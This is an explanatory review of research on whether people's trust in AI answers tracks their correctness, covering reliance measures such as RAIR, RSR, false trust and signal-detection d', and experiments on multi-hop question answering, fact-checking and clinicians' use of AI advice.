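# How reliably users' trust in AI outputs tracks whether those outputs are correct

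## What it means for trust to track correctness

AI systems such as chatbots give some wrong answers, and these often read just like right ones. Users' trust tracks correctness to the extent that they trust the right answers more than the wrong ones. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction test for this in experiments where they know beforehand which answers are correct.

*Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) includes the question "What year did the band that sang 'With Or Without You' form?" Answering it takes two steps, identifying the band (U2) and then finding the year it formed (1976). Suppose an AI gets the first step wrong, naming Simple Minds, and then answers 1977, the year Simple Minds formed. Suppose also that the user sees a screen like the one the study's participants saw, with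 the question, the AI's answer, two sub-questions with the AI's answers to them, and at the bottom a yes-or-no question about whether the main answer is correct.

A user who knows the song will reject the band, and probably the year too, but one who doesn't may well accept both because they fit together. A user might also doubt the band but still accept the year. A wrong band doesn't always lead to a wrong year. If the AI had named the Clash, who also formed in 1976, its final answer would have been right by luck.

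The name of the band is an intermediate result, meaning a sub-answer, plan or reasoning step that the AI produces on the way to its final answer. Some tasks have several. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, by He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), includes a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services that breaks into three parts: that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. A user who sees the AI's answers on these parts as well as its verdict on the whole claim has four things to accept or reject instead of one.

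### Trust, reliance and correctness

Trust is a user's attitude or belief that they can depend on an AI system or on one of its outputs. Reliance is the user's act of adopting or rejecting the output. Correctness is a property of the output alone. If an AI system answers 1977 and the event happened in another year, the answer is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it or does with it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about fifty papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, attributes both mistakes to users misjudging their own ability relative to the system's. Users accept too much when they overrate the system or underrate themselves, and reject too much when they do the opposite.

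These definitions are common but not the only ones in use, and Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, remark that the literature does not define appropriate reliance well. Passi and colleagues quote Fok and Weld's hypothetical case of a person who is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, which this time is wrong. This is overreliance if judged by the outcome, but it was sensible if judged by strategy, meaning whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Most studies judge by the outcome, as do the definitions above. "Overreliance" in this sense means only that the user accepted a wrong output, which even a careful user of a good system will sometimes do.

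Trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour, often go together, but not always. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload or find out what the system can do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention users who have little trust in a system but must rely on it anyway. Some experiments therefore record both trust and reliance. For instance, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has participants rate an assistant and counts how often they follow its advice.

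Earlier authors have used "trust" sometimes for the attitude and sometimes for the behaviour, as He and colleagues note, so a reader has to check what each study recorded. The yes-or-no question about the band measures trust, the attitude, because the participant states a belief about one answer and does not act on it.

### Calibrated trust in research on automation

The idea that trust should match what a machine can do comes from research on automation such as autopilots and industrial controllers. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits it to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir. Much of the later work on AI takes its terms from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*.

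Lee and See began with examples of two kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier named these failures misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

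In their review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. They place this attitude in a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

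They then divide the fit between trust and the system into three properties. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so it is poor if a large change in the system's ability moves the user's trust only slightly. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A person whose trust has high functional specificity might trust a chatbot on the names of bands and distrust it on dates.

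Deciding answer by answer takes specificity about as far as it can go, because the user has to trust one output and distrust the next from the same system. A sound opinion of the system as a whole is not enough for that. Imagine an AI that gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, to three users:

- Ana trusts it completely and accepts all 100.
- Ben has heard that it is right four times in five, so he accepts four answers in five, but he picks them without reading closely. He ends up with about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones.
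- Chloe distrusts it and accepts only what she can confirm, which comes to 50 right answers and no wrong ones.

Ben's general level of trust matches the system's accuracy, but he accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so his acceptance doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. Neither does Ana's. Chloe trusts the system too little, but she is the only one of the three whose acceptance tracks correctness. Researchers would say she has high discrimination (she tells right outputs from wrong ones) and low leniency (she is slow to accept anything). However, she has rejected 30 right answers, so Ana's policy may serve better if a wrong answer does little harm.

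A questionnaire that measures only overall trust would rank Ana first and Chloe last, without showing how well each person's trust tracks correctness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, criticizes much research for still measuring trust as one overall self-report, because calibration is a relation between trust and performance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers who use AI, calls for measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, for each tool and task. On these two measures, Ana scores 100% and 0%, Ben 80% and 20%, and Chloe 62.5% and 100%.

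### The answer-advice-answer experiment

In the usual experiment, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their first answer. The design comes from research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and makes the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues report that studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and 20 had participants answer before they saw the advice. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of those also used the two-stage design.

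Participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's because agreement alone doesn't show that they relied on it. If a participant already thinks that U2 formed in 1976 and the AI gives 1976, the final answer agrees with the AI, but it would probably have been the same without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice coincide. The informative trials are those where they differ, and there the participant should switch if the AI is right and keep the first answer if that was right.

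A study that records only the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can't show whether the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. Suppose a participant wrongly answers 1977, sees that the AI also gives 1977, and keeps that answer. Raees and Papangelis show that the older way of counting scores this as overreliance because the final answer matches the AI's wrong answer. The newer way excludes the trial because the participant made the mistake before seeing the AI's answer.

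Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's makes reliance easier to identify, but in a situation somewhat unlike ordinary use. Few people write down an answer before they consult a chatbot, and doing so may make them more inclined to defend it.

Judging whether trust tracks correctness also requires somebody to know the correct answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have applied calibrated trust well beyond the settings where this holds. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the path's length, but that tells us little about whether the decision was good.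 Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for problems with known options and a checkable answer. They object that medical, legal and personal decisions often lack these features, and that experimenters simplify the decisions to provide them.

Passi and colleagues add a difficulty specific to AI systems that write text. Most experiments treat an output as wholly right or wholly wrong, but a long answer may be right in most places and wrong in one. Showing the intermediate results separately partly addresses this, since each one can be right or wrong by itself. It does not help with advice that has no correct answer, and we can learn little from these experiments about that kind of advice.

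### Two meanings of "correlation"

Researchers often report their findings as correlations. A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together across a set of cases. At 1 the plotted cases lie on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation.

What tracking means depends on whether the cases being compared are outputs or users. When they are outputs, researchers give one user many answers and check whether she accepts the right ones more often than the wrong ones. In this sense, Chloe's trust tracks correctness and Ben's doesn't. When they are users, researchers calculate what share of the wrong intermediate results and what share of the wrong final answers each user accepted, then check whether users who accepted a larger share of one also accepted a larger share of the other.

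Answering one question does not answer the other. Typing is the standard example. People who type faster make fewer mistakes, yet any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster (Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models*). Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, warn that psychologists regularly infer what happens inside a person from differences between people, though the data seldom meet the strict conditions that make this safe.

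A correlation across AI users is easy to mistake for evidence that they can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose half of the users accept everything and the other half reject everything. Across users, accepting wrong intermediate results then correlates perfectly with accepting wrong final answers, even though none of them can tell whether an output is right.

Pooling all users' decisions can make two decisions look linked even when they are independent for each user. Suppose half of the users accept 90% of wrong outputs and the other half accept 10%, and each user's decision about the intermediate result is independent of their decision about the final answer. In the pooled data, people who accepted the wrong intermediate result accept the wrong final answer 82% of the time, while people who rejected it do so 18% of the time. This gap comes entirely from some users being more lenient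 than others, not from any effect of accepting the intermediate result. To show a real link, a study has to test whether the same user accepts the wrong final answer more often on questions where they also accepted the wrong intermediate result.

Experiments on AI users bear on three questions. Do users who accept a wrong intermediate result also accept the wrong final answer? How can researchers measure trust separately from accuracy, so that users aren't credited with good judgement merely because their system is accurate? Is readiness to trust AI a disposition that varies between people and is distinct from their competence at the task?

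## How trust is measured separately from accuracy

In the earlier example, Ana got 80 of 100 answers right only because her AI was accurate. To learn whether someone's trust follows correctness, researchers need measures that don't improve merely because the AI becomes more accurate, which rules out several common measures.

### Questionnaires, ratings and bets

The simplest way to measure trust as an attitude is to ask people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale, and averaged the ratings into one score per person. Five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed instead used a ready-made Trust in Automation questionnaire, with questions about whether the system works reliably and effectively.

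A single overall trust score can't show whether users' trust tracks correctness, so some researchers have participants rate each output. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants to judge whether the AI's answer to each of eight exam problems was correct and to rate their trust in it. Participants also rated the system overall at the end.

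If people rate their trust in each answer, a researcher can subtract a person's average rating of wrong answers from their average rating of right ones. Someone who rates every answer 6 out of 7 has a gap of zero, however accurate the AI is. The gap is two for a person who rates right answers 5 and wrong answers 3, even though that person trusts the AI less overall.

Participants have nothing at stake when they rate their trust, so a researcher may prefer a bet, in which participants stake part of their payment on an output being right. A larger stake suggests more trust, but its size also depends on how much the participant minds losing money. Many researchers instead pay participants for good decisions. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, and Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision.

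Such payments affect how readily people should accept an answer. If participants earn the same for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one, they should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. At work, accepting a wrong answer might do three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. People should then accept only answers that are more than 75% likely to be right, so a standard that was sensible in the experiment would be too lenient at work.

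### Agreement and switching

Measures of reliance start from what people do with the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for three of them:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers
- Switch fraction = answers the user changed to match the AI's ÷ all cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's
- Accuracy with initial disagreement = correct final answers in those cases ÷ all those cases

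When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the user's answer moved toward the AI's. The weight of advice is the distance from the user's first answer to their final one, divided by the distance from their first answer to the AI's. A user who guesses 1980, sees the AI's answer of 1976 and changes their answer to 1978 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Agreement, switching and weight of advice all leave out whether the user was right to move. Schemmer and colleagues therefore divided the disagreements by who was right:

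- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1 and need to be read together. A user who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a user who never switches scores the reverse. In a task with two possible answers, RAIR is the share of correct advice that users accept after initially disagreeing with it, and 1 − RSR is the same share for incorrect advice. If the two shares are equal, users are no more likely to switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

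This gives a way to check the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures. They asked 200 people to decide whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone answered, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. About half also saw which words had influenced the AI. Among those who didn't, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. These people therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, which means they were mostly sticking with their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

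With explanations, people took right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which suggests they could tell the two apart slightly. The rise in RAIR was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Average trust on the questionnaire was nearly the same without explanations (4.45) as with them (4.40), so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed any change in reliance.

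RAIR and RSR also discard a lot of data. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time answers 100 questions with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. We should expect the person to start out right and the AI to be wrong on only three questions, and RSR would be calculated from those three alone.

### False trust and signal detection

Palod and colleagues measure false trust, which they later use to compare ways of showing an AI's reasoning:

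- False trust = wrong outputs the user judged correct ÷ all outputs the user judged correct

This measure gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong. However, Palod and colleagues point out that a user who rejects everything looks best on it. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero.) Rejecting everything doesn't help a user who needs answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures discrimination and leniency separately. The theory assumes that each output strikes the user as more or less plausible. Right outputs seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, and the user accepts whatever lies above some threshold. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The position of the threshold, written c, gives the user's leniency. Researchers estimate both from two acceptance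 rates:

- d' = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)
- c = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the user accepts correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting outputs, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

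To compare the measures, suppose an AI gives three new users the same 100 outputs, 70 of them right. Dev accepts 90% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones. Elena accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Frank accepts 95% of the right ones and about 49% of the wrong ones. In the table below, a correct judgement means accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Dev | Elena | Frank |
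|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 70) | 63 | 56 | 66.5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 30) | 27 | 6 | 14.7 |
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 62% | 81% |
| Correct judgements | 66% | 80% | 82% |
| False trust | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Threshold (c) | −1.28 | 0 | −0.81 |

Dev agrees with the AI most often and does not distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones at all. His false trust of 30% is just the AI's error rate. Elena and Frank are about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but Frank is more lenient. Elena looks much better on false trust, while Frank scores slightly higher on the share of correct judgements. Neither measure shows that they differ only in their threshold for trusting an output.

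*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI at work, applies the same formulas to catching errors. It counts errors corrected and true statements wrongly changed, which gives the same d' but reverses the sign of c. It defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. By this definition, Frank might be over-relying when he checks drug doses but not when he looks for restaurants, even if his acceptance rates are the same.

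The formulas don't work when someone accepts all or none of the outputs, because z is then infinite. A standard fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This can mislead when few outputs are wrong. For example, Ana accepted all 80 right answers and all 20 wrong ones. After the correction, her rates are 99.4% and 97.6%, which gives a d' of about 0.5 for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

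In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These averages give a d' of roughly 0.4, meaning people only weakly distinguished right AI answers from wrong ones, and a c of roughly 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to change their minds.

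Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The procedure produced more accurate decisions on all ten datasets. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of the cases where it was wrong, a d' of roughly 0.5. This means the second person was hardly better than the advised people at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but sided with the AI much more often. Berger and colleagues attribute the advised people's results to both poor discrimination and taking too little advice. Their averages point mostly to the second cause, since the AI was usually right and siding with it more often improved accuracy.

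### How the AI's accuracy changes the measures

Agreement and false trust depend on the AI as well as the user. If the AI is right a share p of the time, and the user accepts a share H of its right outputs and a share F of its wrong ones, then:

- Agreement = pH + (1 − p)F
- Correct judgements = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)
- False trust = (1 − p)F ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

In the next table, Dev, Elena and Frank use two other AI systems, one right half the time and one right 95% of the time. They accept correct and incorrect outputs at the same rates as before, so their d' and c don't change.

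| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dev: agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Dev: correct judgements | 50% | 86% |
| Dev: false trust | 50% | 5% |
| Elena: agreement | 50% | 77% |
| Elena: correct judgements | 80% | 80% |
| Elena: false trust | 20% | 1% |
| Frank: agreement | 72% | 93% |
| Frank: correct judgements | 73% | 93% |
| Frank: false trust | 34% | 3% |

Dev's false trust falls from 50% to 5% although he has learned nothing. With the more accurate AI, he makes more correct judgements than Elena, because she rejects a fifth of the right answers and there are now few wrong ones to catch. All three would make even more correct judgements if they accepted every answer.

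Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate how much accuracy can vary at a given rate of accepting AI outputs when decisions have two options. A person who accepts 70% of the outputs of an AI that is right 70% of the time can be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which outputs they accept. If they accept correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, their expected accuracy is 58%. To have any chance of being more accurate than this AI, a person has to accept more than 40% of its outputs, or more than 80% if the AI is right 90% of the time.

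Anything that makes people accept more AI advice can improve their results without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against taking the higher score to mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

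Experimenters often choose the AI's accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was right 86% of the time but selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Palod and colleagues also used an even split, with four right and four wrong answers. They reasoned that when an AI is nearly perfect, people who trust everything are usually right, and every way of presenting its answers appears to work well. With an even split, researchers also have enough wrong answers to estimate how often people accept them, whereas a test with 20 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time would contain only one.

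An even split is a good way to study discrimination, but the level of false trust it produces is a poor guide to the level for a more accurate system. Putting the new accuracy into the formulas above, as in the table, works only if people keep the same acceptance rates, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people soon over-relied on high-performing automation and under-relied on less reliable automation. A more accurate system may also make different mistakes, and if the obvious ones are gone, those that remain will be harder to spot. Results from experiments in which the AI is right 50% to 70% of the time therefore don't carry over directly to systems that are right far more often.

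### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers also disagree about which decisions should count when measuring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, which they grouped by three views. Ten studies use the traditional view, which is based on whether the AI was right and whether the final decision was right. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The other two use the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

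The table shows how each view labels the same events. It leaves out the two unusual cases where a user and the AI agree and the user then changes their answer.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
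| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

Two studies can report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour because they define the term differently. In the dominance view, a user who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", even though the final answer is correct. The review itself uses "over-reliance" in two ways. In its comparison of the views, the traditional label covers every wrong final decision that follows wrong advice. The formula in its appendix counts only right answers that users changed to wrong ones, and divides that count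 by the number of initial disagreements between user and AI.

A hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses get through needs the traditional count, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if the doctor had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. Measuring how the AI affected the doctor's judgement requires one of the newer views.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. Almost half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. People who know little about a task have little basis for judging an answer, so these studies may understate how well experts tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

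### Influence on clinicians in four medical studies

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs), seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees watched endoscopy videos. The paper gives a total of 330 clinicians, though these groups add up to 314. The AI was right 70% to 80% of the time and was simulated in every study except the X-ray one.

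Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's in 79% of ECG cases and 81% of endoscopy cases, but 27% of the matching decisions were wrong for ECGs and only 11% for endoscopy. Campagner and colleagues call this percentage the error rate in agreement. It is the same measure as false trust, so it also depends on the AI's accuracy. The ECG system was wrong 30% of the time and the endoscopy system 20%, so clinicians who always accepted the AI's advice would have had error rates in agreement of 30% and 20%. The endoscopy group did clearly better than that and the ECG group only slightly better. Some of that margin reflects what the clinicians already knew.

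Campagner and colleagues aim to measure the AI's influence directly. Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the clinician's final decision and the AI's, minus the same figure for the clinician's first decision. It was highest for X-rays, at 0.27. In the MRI study, the final decisions matched the AI's 71% of the time, but the index was zero. Most of that agreement existed before the radiologists saw the advice, and they changed their answer in only 6% of cases. The exact zero is doubtful, since the paper's breakdown of the MRI results gives small positive values for every subgroup, but the influence was clearly weak.

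Another of their measures, appropriate influence, is harder to interpret. It is meant to show whether people rely on the AI more appropriately than they would by chance. It was negative in three of the four studies, including the X-ray study, where the odds of a wrong diagnosis were half as high with the AI as without it. The scoring may explain this. When a clinician and the AI agree on the right diagnosis, the formula counts this as a success only if the clinician becomes more confident. A clinician who was already certain can't meet that condition, so a low value may reflect confidence as much as poor judgement.

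### Measuring the attitude and the behaviour together

Benk and Sokol object that researchers describe calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. In a typical test of calibrated trust, the experimenter varies how reliable the AI is and records how often people follow it, which is also what studies of appropriate reliance record. A paper can therefore report that trust was well calibrated without evidence of what participants believed.

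Behaviour alone can't show whether people trust a system, since they sometimes rely on systems they distrust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The questionnaire is therefore relevant, but far too weakly related to behaviour to replace measuring it. People who reported more reliance also used the AI's explanations somewhat more often, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance.

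Recording both whether users believe advice and whether they follow it also helps researchers decide what to do about overreliance. Someone who believes wrong advice needs help spotting errors, while someone who doubts it but follows it to save time needs a reason to check.

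## Wrong sub-answers and wrong final answers in question answering and fact-checking

People can try to check an AI's answer to a two-step question by looking at how it answers each step. In 2022, Xie and colleagues tested whether this helps people tell right final answers from wrong ones. They used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

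The AI was a version of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, much smaller than the models behind today's chatbots. The researchers trained it on HotpotQA and gave it the passages that held each answer, and it got 91% of 676 questions right. One question asks who is the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning. T5 answered this in a single step, and the researchers separately asked it two sub-questions, who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and who his mother is (Barbara Bush). T5 didn't use its sub-answers to reach its final answer, so the two could contradict each other. A wrong sub-answer was a sign that the model was weak on the topic, not the cause of a wrong final answer.

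### How much a wrong sub-answer reveals

T5's sub-answers were right 85% of the time when its final answer was right, and 64% of the time when its final answer was wrong. BART, another small model, had nearly the same split (86% and 61%). A wrong sub-answer is therefore a weak reason to doubt the final answer. Because T5's final answers were usually right, about 81% of its wrong sub-answers came with a right final answer, so a user who rejected the final answer whenever a sub-answer was wrong would mostly reject right answers.

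For the experiment with people, Xie and colleagues picked 50 questions that T5 had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered incorrectly. This even split makes a wrong sub-answer a stronger sign of a wrong final answer. At the same rates as above, about 70% of wrong sub-answers would come with a wrong final answer. Sub-answers are still a limited guide, though. The percentages above match whole numbers of questions (525 of 617 and 38 of 59), so they probably count the questions on which both sub-answers were right. If so, someone who always knew whether the sub-answers were right, and accepted the final answer only when both were, would judge only 60% of the 100 final answers correctly.

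Fifty people recruited online judged all 100 questions, 20 with each of five displays. Three of the displays included T5's final answer:

| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58% | 83% | about 67% |
| The same, plus the sub-questions | 57% | 79% | about 66% |
| The same, plus the sub-questions and sub-answers | 64% | 82% | about 55% |

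The paper reports the first two columns of figures as accuracy and recall, and the last column is calculated from them. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of correct judgements is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Participants who saw only the question and answer judged 58.2% of answers correctly and accepted 83.5% of the right ones, so they must have rejected about 33% of the wrong ones and accepted the other 67%.

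When people saw the sub-answers, they accepted fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter (d' rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.8). But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they often disagreed with one another about the same answer. The paper's measure of agreement between participants was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

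With the other two displays, people didn't see T5's final answer and had to predict whether it would be right. They saw only the question, sub-questions and sub-answers, and their predictions were correct 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. This suggests that people weren't very good at spotting wrong sub-answers. They probably did better when they saw the final answer because they could notice when it didn't fit the sub-answers.

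This kind of check works only if mistakes produce a mismatch between the sub-answers and the final answer. In the Simple Minds example, the AI names the wrong band and then gives the year that band formed, so the two answers are consistent even though both are wrong.

The benefit also depended on well-written sub-questions. Xie and colleagues had 30 new participants judge 60 of the questions with sub-questions from three other programs. One question was about the French name of the war in which the Prussians occupied a building called the Pavillon du Butard. The first sub-question from a program named ONUS was about the French name of "the war", before anything had established which war it was. With ONUS's sub-questions, people accepted only 54% of right answers and about 48% of wrong ones. The muddled sub-questions seem to have made people distrust T5's answers whether they were right or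 wrong.

People's preferences were also a poor guide to which output helped them. Another 30 people ranked the programs' output and placed ONUS above another program, DecompRC. Yet people judged 58% of answers correctly with DecompRC's sub-questions and 53% with ONUS's.

Participants judged only the final answer to each question, so the experiment can't show whether those who accepted a wrong final answer had also accepted a wrong sub-answer.

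### Showing the AI's steps in a fact-checking task

He and colleagues came closer to this question with an AI that builds its final answer from its sub-answers. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into sub-facts, and a second language model, flan-t5-xl, judges each one true or false using passages from Wikipedia. The system then combines these judgements into a verdict on the whole claim.

The system was right on 67.7% of 1,127 three-part claims, from which the researchers chose ten, half of them true. The AI was right on seven. In each of the other three, it had also judged at least one sub-fact wrongly. One of these claims concerns a group of emigrants known as the Travelling Church, and has these parts:

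- The emigrants took no slaves with them.
- They travelled over the frozen and dangerous Cumberland Gap.
- The Cumberland Gap is a pass through the Cumberland Mountains, within the Appalachians.

A claim like this is true only if every part of it is true. This claim was false, but the AI called it true because it got one part wrong.

The participants were 233 online workers, who earned £4 plus 5p for each correct decision. They judged each claim from the Wikipedia passages, saw the AI's verdict, and then made a final choice of true or false. The researchers divided them into four groups:

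- **Verdict only.** Participants judged the claim as a whole and then saw only the AI's verdict on it.
- **Steps shown.** Participants judged the claim as a whole, and then saw the AI's verdict along with the three sub-facts and the AI's answer on each.
- **Step by step.** Participants judged each sub-fact themselves before they saw the AI's verdict and its answers on the sub-facts.
- **Step by step with ratings.** Participants did the same, but also rated how well each passage supported the sub-fact. The researchers hoped this would make them read more carefully.

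The table gives each group's average scores. Team performance is the share of final decisions that were correct.

| | Verdict only | Steps shown | Step by step | Step by step with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Team performance | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The AI alone would have scored 0.70. Only the verdict-only group matched that, and scores fell as the researchers added more to the task.

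RSR fell from 0.73 to 0.47 when people were shown the AI's steps. People who saw only the verdict gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 27% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 60% of the time, so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad. Among people who saw the steps, these figures were 53% and 54%, which means they followed the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

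RSR is a rough measure here. The AI was wrong on only three claims, so many people's scores depend on one or two decisions, and the standard deviations are between 0.43 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the differences in RSR between the groups are statistically significant (p = 0.003), while the differences in RAIR are not. The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

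He and colleagues also conclude that showing the steps increased reliance overall, and they describe the rise in agreement from 0.80 to 0.83 as significant. But their results table doesn't list a significant difference between these two groups. It shows only that both agreed with the AI more than the two step-by-step groups did. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer rose from 0.47 to 0.54, which was not significant either. The evidence that people gave up right answers more often is stronger than the evidence that they followed the AI more overall.

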